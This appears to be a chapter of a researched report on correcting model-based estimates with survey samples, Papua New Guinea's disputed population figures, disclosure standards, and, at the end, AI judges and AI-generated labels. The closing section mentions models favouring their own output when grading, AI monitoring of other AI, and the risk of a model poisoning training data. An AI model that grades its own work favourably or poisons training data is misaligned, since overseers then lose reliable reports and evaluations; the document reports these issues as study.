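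The method that best identifies poor households at first can become less accurate than the alternative as its data age, so a government that compares methods only at the start may choose the one that ages worse. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) compared a proxy means test in Burkina Faso with villagers' rankings of their neighbours. The test was 14 percent more accurate at first, but the rankings were better at identifying who was poor later on.

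Aiken and colleagues weighed the cost of new surveys against the money that goes to the wrong households, and concluded that most programmes should update both the register and the model every one to three years. In the draft, programmes that pay very little per registered household should update them only every six to ten years, because better targeting would save less than the surveys cost.

These rates can help a government plan its next survey, but they can't replace it. The surveys in the draft were all conducted between 2008 and 2019, before the pandemic, and each measured the same households' consumption more than once. A government that has stopped measuring consumption can't tell whether its model is losing accuracy as slowly as Tanzania's or as fast as Uganda's.

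## How much measurement is enough to correct a model?

A survey of a few hundred randomly chosen households can be enough for a government to estimate its poverty model's average error and remove it. Combined with the model's predictions, data from those households is as informative as a larger sample would be on its own.

### Adding back the average error

The satellite estimate for the imaginary village assumed 4.1 people in each of 120 buildings, or 492 people. Suppose a better model predicts more people under larger roofs, and its predictions also average 4.1. Enumerators visit 30 houses chosen at random and find an average of 4.7 people, which would put the village's population at 564. But the model's predictions for those 30 houses average 4.4, because the sample included more large houses than usual. The model was therefore 0.3 too low on average for the sampled houses. Adding 0.3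 to the village-wide average of 4.1 gives 4.4 people per house, or 528 people. That is closer to the full count of 540 than either the survey alone or the satellite estimate.

The general formula is:

corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average of (measured value − prediction) in the sample

With n measured households and N predictions, its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is:

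standard error = √(Var(e)/n + Var(ŷ)/N)

Here e is the prediction error and ŷ the prediction, as before. N is usually so large that the second term hardly matters. A survey without a model has a standard error of √(Var(y)/n), so the model helps if its errors vary less than the true values do.

Suppose an office measures welfare in 500 random households and has a model's predictions for a million. True welfare has a variance of 1. The model explains 60 percent of that variance, which leaves errors with a variance of 0.4, but every prediction has become 0.3 too high since the model was trained.

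| Method | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of a million predictions | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| 500 measured households, no model | 0 | 0.045 |
| Predictions corrected with the same 500 households | 0 | 0.028 |
| 1,250 measured households, no model | 0 | 0.028 |

The correction removes the bias because the predictions are also 0.3 too high, on average, in the sample. Without the correction, the average would be 0.3 too high even with ten million predictions. A random sample of 11 households, with no model, has a standard error of about 0.3, so it would typically be at least as accurate as the million uncorrected predictions.

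The 1,250 comes from a rule that Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, derive for this case:

effective sample size = n / (1 − R²)

At an R² of 0.6, that is 500 / 0.4, or 1,250. Under the same rule, a weak model adds little. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys of opinions and health, with covariates from the much larger American Community Survey. Models trained on survey data raised the effective sample size by 7 to 12 percent when estimating averages, so 1,000 interviews gave about the same precision as 1,100 would have without a model. Large language models that answered as simulated respondents added less.

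Wealth is easier to predict from satellite images than opinions are from age and income. With a wealth map that has an R² of 0.75, a survey could in principle reach the same precision with a quarter as many households. But an R² that high is usually calculated across a whole country or continent, and the model may explain much less of the variation within one district. Even a good model only reduces the number of households needed by a fixed factor, so halving the standard error still takes four times as many.

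### An old estimator with new uses

Survey statisticians have used this idea for decades. Salerno and colleagues trace it to work on "double sampling" by Neyman in 1938 and Bose in 1943, in which a survey team records a variable that is cheap to measure for a large sample and one that is expensive to measure for a small part of that sample. The corrected average above is the difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976.

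In 2023 the same formula became popular among machine-learning researchers as prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two are algebraically identical for an average, and complains that the newer literature doesn't fully acknowledge this. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the name, does acknowledge it in its discussion of related work. It mainly broadened the method, so that it accepts predictions from any model trained on other data, even one whose workings are secret. The method also covers medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and can handle certain differences between the measured sample and the population.

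They tested it on data where the answer was already known. One test used 1,596 parcels of Amazon rainforest with reliable deforestation records, collected largely through field visits. They hid most of the records and used satellite-based predictions in their place. With the predictions, they needed 21 measured parcels to show that forest had been lost, compared with 35 without them. In a test on health insurance in California, the reduction was proportionally smaller, from 6,653 people to 5,569. Intervals calculated from uncorrected predictions missed the true value in every application.

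A very poor model can make the basic formula less precise than using the sample alone, because the model's noise adds to the error. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the predictions by a weight that falls towards zero when they are uninformative. Mozer shows that this version, too, has an older equivalent, the generalized regression estimator.

The extension to regressions matters for programme evaluation, where shrinkage makes effects look too small. In the charity's trial across 10,000 villages, cash raised true welfare by 0.20 but predicted welfare by only 0.10. An evaluator can measure some villages in each group, correct each group's average separately and recover the 0.20. Correcting both groups by the average error across all the villages would leave the estimate at 0.10, because the correction cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. Mozer proves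 that this bias equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, so measuring more villages doesn't reduce it.

Correcting each group separately makes the estimate less precise. With 500 measured villages, 250 in each group, the 95 percent interval would be about 0.20 ± 0.12. The uncorrected analysis reported a narrower interval of ± 0.03, but it was centered on the wrong number.

### What kind of sample works

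The correction assumes that the average error in the sample resembles the average error in the population. Random selection justifies this assumption. If the survey is more likely to select some households than others, the office weights the errors as it would weight survey answers. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) notes that the weighted estimator is unbiased however bad the model is.

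A convenience sample does not give this protection. Suppose the predictions are 0.1 too high for the 70 percent of households near a main road and 0.5 too high for the rest, so the average error is 0.22. If enumerators visit only households near roads, they will subtract 0.1 and leave a bias of 0.12, whether they visit 500 households or 50,000. Mali's post-enumeration survey had this problem because it left out the insecure zones where the census relied most on a model.

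An old sample corrects only the errors the model made when the sample was collected. If the model was accurate in 2020 and is 0.3 too high in 2026, its average error for the 2020 households will be zero, and the correction will leave the 2026 estimates 0.3 too high.

Old measurements can sometimes still be used, if the office knows what has stayed the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted plankton in images that an underwater instrument had taken in 2014, using only labels from 2013. Plankton made up a different share of the particles in the two years. They assumed, however, that the software still confused plankton with other particles at the same rates. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of plankton and mistakes 20 percent of other particles for plankton. If it labels 41 percent of the new images as plankton, the true share p follows from:

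0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.41, so p = 0.30

The method's interval contained the true count, which the researchers could check because people had also labelled the 2014 images. For poverty, the equivalent assumption is that poor households in 2026 look like poor households in 2020. A doubling of food prices could make that assumption false.

The measurements must also be independent of the model. A model flexible enough to memorise its 500 training households would make no errors on them, so a correction calculated from those households would be zero even if the model made large errors elsewhere. Adjusting the measurements towards the model, as officials in Madhya Pradesh did with crop cuts they considered biased, also hides the model's errors. Independent measurements can still be biased, and the corrected estimate inherits any bias they have.

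An office with only one sample can still use it for both training and correction. It usually splits the sample into parts, trains the model on some and calculates the model's errors on the others. This makes bias small in large samples, but many offices want a guarantee for the sample they have. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) explains that offices have traditionally relied on random selection because estimates that depend on a model, though often more accurate, may be invalid if the model is wrong.

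Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, offer such a guarantee for population totals. Most of them work or have worked at national statistical offices. In the simplest case, their procedure is:

1. Draw a simple random sample and measure it.
2. Split it at random into a training set and a test set.
3. Train the model on the first and record its errors on the second.
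4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many different splits.
5. Average the models' predictions for the unmeasured units and subtract the average test error.

The error in the estimated total averages exactly zero across all the samples and splits that chance could have produced. This holds for any algorithm and doesn't require a large sample.

They tried the correction on 10,000 satellite images, some showing coffee fields, by repeatedly measuring 200 and predicting the others. With one poorly chosen set of covariates, the uncorrected method underestimated the share of coffee fields by an average of 1.8 percentage points. The correction cut the error to 0.1 points, within the noise of the simulation. But accuracy for individual images fell from 94.4 to 92.2 percent, because shifting every predicted probability by the same amount pushed some below 0 or above 1. With better covariates, accuracy hardly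 changed. An office might therefore publish the corrected total but use the original predictions to decide which fields to inspect.

### A correct total with wrong districts

A national correction can be right on average but still leave errors in almost every district. If the predictions are 0.3 too high in one district and 0.3 too low in another of the same size, the average error is zero, so a correction based on that average leaves both errors unchanged. Each district needs its own correction, estimated from a sample taken in that district.

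If the 500 households are spread evenly over 50 districts, each district gets ten. The standard error for a district is then √(0.4/10), or 0.20, compared with 0.028 for the country. Reducing the district error to 0.10 takes 40 households per district, or 2,000 in all. Without the model, the same precision would take 5,000.

Salerno and colleagues corrected turnout estimates for Florida voters by assuming that they knew the true race of 20 percent of the voters. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.02 percentage points for white voters and from 1.71 to 0.58 for the group labelled "Other". For Black voters it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.18, because the original estimate was almost right by luck and the correction added some random error. An office that corrects estimates for many small groups can expect a few such cases.

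Offices can reduce the noise by averaging each district's correction with the national one, as Fay and Herriot did when they combined surveys with predictions. But this partly restores the assumption that the model makes the same errors in different places, and the corrections depend on that assumption most in districts with the smallest samples.

### Correcting shrinkage without new measurements

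For many programmes, nobody will pay for even a small new survey. Pettersson and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections that use only the measurements collected when the map was made. They call the approach "one map, many trials" because the map's makers can estimate the correction once and evaluators of different programmes can reuse it.

The simpler version takes measured places that the model didn't train on and fits a line that relates the predictions to the true values:

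ŷ = k × y + m

It then reverses the line, so that each corrected prediction is (ŷ − m)/k. In the charity's trial k is 0.5, so dividing the estimated effect of 0.10 by 0.5 gives the correct 0.20.

The other version, Tweedie's correction, doesn't assume a straight line. It uses the variance of the prediction errors, σ², and the distribution of the predictions, p(ŷ):

corrected prediction = ŷ − σ² × (slope of log p at ŷ)

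The distribution's slope is positive below a peak and negative above it, so the formula moves each prediction away from the peak. With normal distributions and an R² of 0.5, the formula doubles every prediction's distance from the average, as dividing by 0.5 does.

In a simulation, the effects estimated from uncorrected predictions were about 54 percent as large as the true effects, and either correction brought them to about the right size. The researchers then compared villages with and without aid projects in African survey data, once with measured wealth and once with predictions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the effects estimated from uncorrected predictions differed from those based on measured wealth by 0.69 points on average. Tweedie's correction reduced the difference to 0.57. Prediction-powered inference did worse, at 0.73, when it had fresh measurements for 10 percent of the villages,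 but it did better than Tweedie's correction when it had measurements for more of them.

Without new measurements, the correction depends on the assumption that, among villages with the same true wealth, predictions don't differ systematically between those in the programme and those outside it. A programme that provides free metal roofs would violate this assumption. If the roofs raise predicted wealth by 0.10 while families consume no more than before, dividing by 0.5 doubles the false benefit to 0.20. The evaluator can't tell this false benefit from a real one without new measurements.

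The corrections also fail if the relationship between images and wealth changes after the map is made. The African test could show little about this because the researchers randomly split the same surveys into training and evaluation sets. The corrections are much better than no correction for a trial that ends soon after the last survey and doesn't directly alter what appears in satellite images. They can't replace a current sample for annual poverty figures, because the government wants to know what has changed since the last survey.

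### Where should the enumerators go?

An error range for each place can show where a survey would help most. Pettersson and colleagues (2026) produced such ranges for their African wealth map with a technique called conformal prediction. Their model first predicts a low and a high value for each neighbourhood. The researchers then check how far measured values fall outside these ranges in neighbourhoods the model hasn't seen, and widen every range by the margin needed to include 90 percent of the measured values.

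The guarantee needs the same kind of sample as the average correction, and it holds only on average. Intervals that contain the truth in 90 percent of all neighbourhoods might contain it in 97 percent of cities and 80 percent of remote villages. The researchers advise agencies to budget for a small, recent survey in each region where they use the model, and to repeat it as conditions change.

To make the intervals more useful for classifying neighbourhoods as above or below the poverty line, the researchers calibrated them separately on neighbourhoods on each side of the line. This left 31 percent of neighbourhoods unclassified, whereas standard intervals would have left 66 percent.

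SAFE is a procedure for surveying only the neighbourhoods whose eligibility for aid is uncertain. An agency first decides what share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to miss. It then gives nothing to neighbourhoods that are confidently above the eligibility line, pays those confidently below it without a visit, and surveys the rest. In simulations for 17 countries, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than either surveying all neighbourhoods or paying all of them. However, the comparison favoured SAFE because its designers set the whole budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so a full survey would have left no money for aid.

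Statisticians have a similar rule for estimating an average. Neyman's allocation, from his 1934 paper on random selection, puts more of the sample where errors vary more:

sample in an area ∝ population of the area × standard deviation of its errors

Suppose 80 percent of households live in areas where the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 20 percent live in areas where it is 1.0. A sample of 500 allocated in proportion to population would include 100 households from the harder areas. Under Neyman's rule, it would include 167. The national standard error falls only from 0.028 to 0.027, but in the harder areas it falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Salerno and colleagues describe newer methods that apply the same principle to individual cases, using a model to help choose which ones to measure.

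These methods can still correct an average because every household keeps a known chance of selection, and the office weights the results accordingly. SAFE surveys only the places where the model is uncertain, to decide who should get aid, so it can't reveal a mistake in a place where the model was confident. An agency that uses SAFE also needs to visit a random selection of the places the model has already classified.

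### A permanent measurement budget

An office can set its budget by first deciding how much error is acceptable in each figure that decisions depend on. The table applies the sample-size rule to a country of 50 districts, with welfare again measured in standard deviations.

| R² of the model | Households for a national standard error of 0.02 | Households for a standard error of 0.10 in every district |
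|---:|---:|---:|
| No model | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 0.10 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.75 | 625 | 1,250 |
| 0.90 | 250 | 500 |

The R² should come from the latest random sample, and for the last column it should describe differences within districts. The numbers in the table are minimums because they assume the sampled households are scattered across the country. To save on travel, survey teams usually visit several households in one village, where the model's errors tend to be alike. If they visit ten per village and the errors within a village have a correlation of 0.1, the office needs 1.9 times as many households.

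Correcting the tails takes more measurement than correcting the average. Adding the same correction to every prediction doesn't restore the missing spread, so a poverty rate calculated from the corrected predictions can still be far off. The office has to correct the rate itself, by comparing which households are poor with which ones the model classed as poor. In the earlier example with an R² of 0.5, the model classed 7.9 percent of households as poor. Out of every 1,000 households, it missed 107 that were poor and wrongly included 27 that were not, a net error of 8.0 percentage points. Adding this to the model's rate gives the true rate of 15.9 percent.

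But the model reduces the required sample much less for the poverty rate than for average welfare, where it would halve it. To estimate the poverty rate with a standard error of one percentage point, the office needs to measure about 1,340 households without a model, 1,280 with the model's yes-or-no classifications, or 960 with its predicted probability that each household is poor. An office that planned its survey around the R² for average welfare would therefore measure too few households to track poverty.

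The office should set a minimum sample for each group that matters to policy, such as displaced people or remote communities, and shouldn't cut it just because the national R² improves. But if the office draws its sample from a list of mapped buildings, people in unmapped buildings, like those in remote parts of Colombia, can't be selected, and the correction will leave them out just as the model did. The office should sample areas of land instead, including some where the model predicts that nobody lives.

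Surveying part of the sample each year, instead of running one large survey every five years, gives the office a current estimate of the model's average error. With 500 scattered households a year and a standard error of 0.028, a bias of 0.1 would usually be detectable in the first year. District results would have to combine several years of data, so they would take longer to show a change. If the national error changes sharply, the office can bring forward the larger district samples and retrain the model. To do this, it would need to keep some money in reserve for years when the model fails.

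## Who decides that an estimate is official, and what must be disclosed?

A model estimate becomes official when a government adopts it, usually through its statistical office. Most adoptions attract little attention, but Papua New Guinea's caused a public dispute because the government withheld the first population estimate, which was almost double its own figure.

### Seventeen million people or nine

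Papua New Guinea counted 5.2 million people in 2000 and 7.3 million in 2011. Many observers distrusted the second count. According to the Lowy Institute's *PNG needs census not more population estimates*, senior staff had no experience running a census, and the statistical office had no proper list of households. The pandemic then delayed the next census from 2020 to 2024. In 2021 WorldPop, UNFPA and the statistical office began modelling the population instead, with Australian funding.

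In December 2022 the newspaper *The Australian* obtained the unpublished estimate of Papua New Guinea's population, which was 17 million. The official estimate at the time was 9.4 million. The National's *Leaked report of PNG population an assumption, says Marape* quotes Prime Minister James Marape, who thought the true figure was between 9 and 11 million. UNFPA's country representative said someone had leaked the number before the government had finished reviewing it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Mapping the Unseen* reports that the government suppressed the study.

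The government had a motive to reject the figure of 17 million people, which would have lowered average income from 7,110 to 3,896 kina a year and moved the country from the lower-middle-income group to the low-income one. But it also had good reasons to doubt the figure. The population would have had to grow by about 5.5 percent a year since 2000 to reach 17 million, while even the disputed 2011 census implied only 3.1 percent. Census officials also argued that outside the towns, a structure that looks like a house often isn't a household.

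Nobody involved could know the true figure. The government was comparing the model with a projection from a census few people trusted. The modellers had recent head counts for about half the country, but they knew their satellite data missed settlements under trees. Outsiders couldn't judge the method because they hadn't seen it.

In July 2023 the statistical office published a much lower model estimate of 11,781,559 for 2021. According to WorldPop's *Modelled Population Estimates for Papua New Guinea, version 1.0* (2023), the model used counts from 16,903 of the country's 32,100 census units to predict the population of the other 15,197. Most of the counts came from Rotarians Against Malaria, a charity that lists the members of every household before it hands out bed nets.

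*Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys and partially observed settlement data* (Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the final model corrected for buildings hidden by trees. Suppose a forest village has 450 people in 100 houses, but the satellite detects only 30 of the houses. A simple model would calculate 15 people per detected building. For a similar village in open grassland, where the satellite detects all 100 houses, it would then predict 1,500 people instead of 450. The corrected model first predicts how built-up each place should be, from covariates such as slope and distance to roads, and then calculates people per building. This correction lowered the estimates for most provinces. Nnanatu and colleagues do not say whether the leaked estimate of 17 million came from a model without it.

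### What the census settled

The census ran from June to October 2024. During the count, Marape said the total might reach about 12 million, according to Islands Business' *PNG population closer to 12 million*. The PNG National Statistical Office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025) gives the total as 10,185,363.

The competing figures refer to different years, so the table projects each one to 2024 at 2.6 percent a year, the growth rate between the last two censuses. The table includes an independent projection from the 2000 census in *Estimating the population of Papua New Guinea in 2020* (Bourke and Allen, 2023).

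| Figure | Original value (millions) | Carried forward to 2024 (millions) | Difference from the census |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Government estimate, 2022 | 9.4 | 9.9 | −3% |
| Bourke and Allen, 2020 | 8.8 to 9.6 | 9.8 to 10.6 | −4% to +4% |
| Leaked model estimate, 2021 | 17 | 18.4 | +80% |
| Official model estimate, 2021 | 11.8 | 12.7 | +25% |
| Census, 2024 | 10.2 | 10.2 | |

The traditional projections came much closer to the census than either model estimate. This is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because the projections were also based on censuses. If enumerators miss the same remote villages in every census, the projections and the new count will agree, but both will be too low.

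RNZ's *PNG census woes deepen as unpaid enumerators withhold data* reported that some census enumerators who were still waiting for their pay refused to hand over their data. The PNG National Statistical Office's presentation *Papua New Guinea 2024 Population Census* (2025) lists remoteness, security and weather among the obstacles to full coverage, and lists an evaluation of the census as a task for 2025–26. The final figures include no estimate of how many people the enumerators missed.

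If the official model estimate of 11.8 million is right, the census missed about one person in five. It would still have missed 14 percent if the population had not grown since 2021. If the leaked figure of 17 million is right, the census missed at least 40 percent. The census therefore makes 17 million very implausible, while 11.8 million is probably too high but harder to rule out.

The two official figures differ most in the Highlands, where the model estimated 4.57 million people and the census counted 3.63 million. This difference accounts for nearly 60 percent of the national gap. In the Southern region, which includes the capital, the model's estimate was only 4 percent higher than the census count.

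The statistical office could use data it already has to compare the census with the earlier bed-net head counts in the 16,903 units that the model learned from. If the census found far fewer people in those units, one of the two field counts must be wrong. The bed-net counts might be too high, for example, because larger households qualified for more nets. If the two counts agree, the gap must come from the 15,197 units whose population the model predicted.

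Whatever the explanation, the model's error range was misleading. Nnanatu and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 11.64 to 12.03 million, but carrying the census count back to 2021 at the same growth rate gives about 9.4 million. WorldPop had warned in 2023 that systematic biases probably remained, and an interval based on random variation can't account for such biases.

In September 2023, before the census, the PNG National Statistical Office used the model estimate as the starting point for its *Population Projections 2024-2050* (2023), which it released jointly with UNFPA. The projections put the population at 20 million by 2045, but the same average growth from the census figure would give about 16 million. In December 2025 UNFPA announced the lower census total in *10 million Population confirmed for Papua New Guinea* (2025). According to Dumavi's *NSO Releases 2024 Provincial Census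 Figures Report* (2026), the statistical office launched a report in November 2026 with the census figures for each province.

### Counting people without meeting them

Even an accurate model estimate could be the wrong way to count a population. Darin raises this objection after modelling the population of the parts of Burkina Faso that enumerators couldn't reach. She worked from an office thousands of kilometres away, and wondered afterwards whether she had damaged the relationship between the state and its citizens.

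People can refuse to answer a census taker who comes to their door. In 1911 British suffragettes refused to take part in the census because they couldn't vote. People can't refuse to be counted when the a government estimates population from satellite images, as South Africa's apartheid government did in 1991 for Soweto, a black township its enumerators could not enter. For Darin, the doorstep meeting is also one of the few occasions when the state sees and hears every citizen on the same terms.

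Darin also worries about who holds the expertise. Academic partners, often in richer countries, have led most of these modelling projects. Statisticians in sub-Saharan Africa depend on fieldwork for much of their pay, so a method that replaces fieldwork also weakens their offices. She warns of a return to "expert colonialism" and cites the dispute in Papua New Guinea as a contest between a national office and outside experts. She prefers the approach in Colombia, where the academics taught their method to the statistics office. She wants a body accountable to citizens to check and endorse any estimate before it becomes official.

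WorldPop also trained officials in Papua New Guinea, according to its *Intercensal modelled population estimates for Papua New Guinea*. But training solves only part of the problem. Nnanatu and colleagues acknowledge that their model's complexity is a disadvantage, because a government needs strong skills in Bayesian statistics to understand and own the results. A prime minister whose own statisticians can't explain an estimate has little choice but to trust it or reject it.

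The main reply to Darin is that people missing from the figures may also miss out on clinics, schools and vaccines. She accepts this, and writes that poorly represented groups risk political and social invisibility. Where war or lack of money has already prevented a census, census takers would not have met residents at their doors anyway.

Rejecting a model estimate doesn't postpone the decisions that depend on population figures either. Papua New Guinea's government created seven new electoral districts in 2022 using the distrusted 2011 census. By law, a district's population may differ from the average by up to 20 percent. The Lowy Institute article's writer had earlier found that 21 of the 89 original districts were too large and 32 too small, and some remained too large after the split.

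However, a bad estimate can also make people invisible. Darin describes how officials in eastern Chad overestimated the population between 2006 and 2010. Death rates are deaths divided by population, so the published rates were a quarter of the true ones, and a health emergency looked much milder than it was. The reply to Darin therefore supports publishing a model estimate with an honest account of its errors, but not assuming that any figure is better than none.

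The bed-net counts may offer a partial compromise. Somebody did visit those villages, and the residents got nets in return for their details, though they gave those details to a charity and not to the state for a census. Nnanatu and colleagues propose that health campaigns use model estimates to plan their visits, then count people during the visits and return the counts to the modellers, so that each round supplies new measurements.

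### When an estimate can decide a seat

An estimate used to allocate seats in parliament needs a different level of proof from one used to plan a vaccination campaign. According to Darin, 54 constitutions mentioned the census by 2020, and 32 of them linked it to elections. Courts have examined the question most closely in the United States, where the constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" every ten years to divide the seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

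For the 2000 census, the Census Bureau planned to visit only a random sample of the households that didn't return their forms. If 800 of the 1,000 homes in a neighbourhood replied by post, staff would visit 100 of the other 200 and use the results to estimate the remaining 100. A separate survey of about 750,000 homes would then correct the totals for people the census had missed.

The Supreme Court blocked this plan by five votes to four in *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives* (1999). The majority relied on the Census Act, which requires the government to use sampling where feasible but makes an exception for dividing House seats among the states. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution also forbids sampling for that purpose. The Bureau could still use sampling for other purposes, such as producing statistics used to distribute federal money.

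The Bureau then tried to reach every household, and used imputation for the addresses where it failed. It assumed that each of these homes had the same number of residents as the nearest similar home that had also not returned its form. Imputation added 1.2 million people, or 0.4 percent of the population. The increase was proportionally larger in North Carolina than in Utah, by enough to give North Carolina a House seat that Utah would otherwise have won.

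Utah sued and lost in *Utah v. Evans* (2002). The majority held that imputation was not sampling, because the Bureau had set out to count everyone and was only filling gaps. It also held that the Constitution allowed imputation, at least in these circumstances, where the Bureau had made every effort to reach each household, the inference affected a tiny share of people, and leaving them out would have been less accurate. The majority thought manipulation unlikely under those conditions. Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed on the constitutional point, arguing that the founders had chosen the words "actual Enumeration" to rule out estimates.

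Neyman's argument for random sampling implies that the court should have ruled the opposite way in both cases, because the Bureau could calculate the error only for the plan the court blocked. But the court was interpreting a law that specifically mentions sampling, and its concern about manipulation is reasonable, since a party that can choose the model after seeing the results might be able to determine who wins a seat.

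The conditions in *Utah v. Evans* apply only to American law, but they are a useful test elsewhere. Mali's census meets some of them nationally, although 4.2 percent of its population count came from a model, ten times the American share. It does much worse in Tombouctou, where at least 18 percent of the count came from the model. Papua New Guinea's 2021 estimate would fail outright, because nobody had tried to count everyone.

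### What the producers must disclose

UNFPA helped to produce the Papua New Guinea estimate, and had issued guidance on such work the year before the project began. *The Value of Modelled Population Estimates for Census Planning and Preparation* (2020) warns that a model estimate should not be treated like a true count. But it also lists estimates as a substitute for enumeration in places that census staff can't reach, and doesn't require the office to label them in the published tables.

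The guidance also sets no limit on uncertainty, and notes that no mechanism exists for deciding how much is acceptable. It mentions a rule of thumb from surveys that a figure is unreliable if its standard deviation is more than 33 percent of its value, though the printed text mistakenly says "less than". Even when corrected, the rule would be generous, because a district estimated to have 10,000 people could pass with a 95 percent range from about 3,500 to 16,500.

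Health estimates have a stricter standard. A group convened by the World Health Organization produced the *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (GATHER) in 2016. Under its 18-item checklist, producers should list their data sources, explain how they chose and tested the model, and say how others can get the computer code. They should also publish a measure of uncertainty and explain which sources of error it includes and leaves out. That explanation would have been especially useful in Papua New Guinea. Meeting all 18 items makes it possible for outsiders to check an estimate but doesn't guarantee that the estimate is correct.

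*A Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms* (Yung, Tam and colleagues, 2022) proposes five criteria for statistical offices choosing between methods: accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness. An office that applied them would have to ask whether it could explain a model to its users and reproduce the model's results from the same data. But the framework is mainly for decisions inside the office, and doesn't specify what the office must tell readers of the final table.

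WorldPop's 2023 release met much of the GATHER reporting guidelines by including the code, a methods report and uncertainty ranges for every province and district. Outsiders still can't repeat the whole calculation because the company Planet supplied the building map and had not made it public.

The range was dropped at the next step. The PNG National Statistical Office's booklet, *National Population Estimate 2021*, gives the total as 11,781,559 with no range. Its section headed "How accurate is the estimate?" explains that accuracy varies between national and local figures, and that the estimate doesn't replace a census. A month after the office released its projections, RNZ's *PNG's population growth to present challenges* (2023) attributed an "estimated population of 11.7 million" to the office. The article kept the word "estimated", but that word could equally describe a projection from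 a census.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization labels every value in its main database, FAOSTAT, with a letter showing its origin, such as A for an official figure, E for an estimate and I for an imputed value. Anyone who downloads the data also gets the letters, and can leave out the imputed values or check whether they affect a result. This is clearly better than a note in a report's introduction. But the letters are in a separate column, so they are lost if an analyst copies only the numbers. The letter A also shows who supplied a figure, not how it was produced, and a government may have modelled the figure before supplying it.

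A single letter also can't describe the total for a region that has one counted district and one modelled district. A statistical office could avoid this problem by publishing the number of people it counted and the number it modelled in separate columns. Suppose the first district has 40,000 people, all counted, and the second has 5,000 counted and 15,000 modelled. The region then has 45,000 counted and 15,000 modelled, which shows that a quarter of its total was modelled. Mali's statistical office already publishes this split for the whole country, so it must have the figures to do the same for every region.

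None of these standards gives rights to the people an estimate affects. A soybean grower in Madhya Pradesh who doubts the satellite-based yield figure needs to know how the state calculated it, and needs someone with the power to order a crop cut. Darin's proposals would help with the first need. She wants every producer of population figures, including private companies, to publish its methods and, where possible, its code, and to share anonymised totals through a public library of demographic data. Citizens could then compare competing estimates.

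## Do AI systems trained and judged by other AI systems face the same problem?

AI developers also need judgements that are slow and expensive to collect. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot gives sound medical advice could ask doctors to read 10,000 of its answers or have a language model grade them overnight. The model's grades are AI-generated labels, meaning judgements, scores or categories that an AI system assigns and developers use as if a person or a test had supplied them.

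In the terms of official statistics, the AI's grade is the model estimate. The measurement is a doctor's careful reading, or a later check of whether the advice worked. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a simple AI judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the work to grade, C is any other information the judge receives, and ŷ is the verdict. The formula has the same form as a population model's f(x). Suppose the recommended dose of a drug changed last month, and neither the judge's training data nor C includes the change. The judge will keep approving the old dose, just as the satellite estimate stayed at 492 when half the imaginary village left.

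### Where AI-generated labels enter

Developers once relied mainly on people to compare a chatbot's answers and pick the better ones for training. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic replaced part of that work with a method called Constitutional AI:

1. A model answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. It criticises and rewrites its answers according to a written list of principles, the "constitution", and developers train it on the rewritten versions.
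3. The retrained model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle.
4. Developers train a preference model to predict those choices, then use its scores as the reward in further training.

People wrote the principles and still supplied the helpfulness labels, but AI-generated labels replaced human ones for harmfulness, so the preference model in step 4 resembles a map trained on another map.

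Developers also use AI judges to test finished models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) argued for this on the grounds that human ratings were costly and open-ended questions had no answer key that a simple program could use. An AI judge could instead choose between two answers or score a single answer. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) recounts that in an early test, GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

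That was a check against human judgement, so it is better evidence than agreement between two models would be. But a judge can be broadly right and still miss finer differences. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* also describes a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its ten grades distinguished only about three levels of quality.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* reports that by November 2026 developers were using AI verdicts to compare models, supply rewards during training and filter AI-generated training data. Some also use AI to monitor other AI. In a report on the risks from its models, Anthropic lists AI-assisted review of code changes among the measures that can block a harmful action, and examines how well it can detect problems by checking records afterwards. It also considers the risk that a model could poison training data. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security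 Report* (2026) includes monitoring in its plans for keeping AI systems under control.

### Grading their own work

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on work that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing charts. It grades the results by hand, against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

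Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to human work that people had judged to be better. Without that human judgement, the preference wouldn't necessarily show bias, since a strong model may have produced the best answer. A company that asked one of these models whether it could replace an analyst would therefore get an overly favourable answer.

A reader's comment on *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests why a model might favor its own answers. To grade an answer, a judge in effect has to answer the question itself and compare the results. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so one will often mark the other's mistake as correct. The commenter points out that the same would happen if a person graded their own exam.

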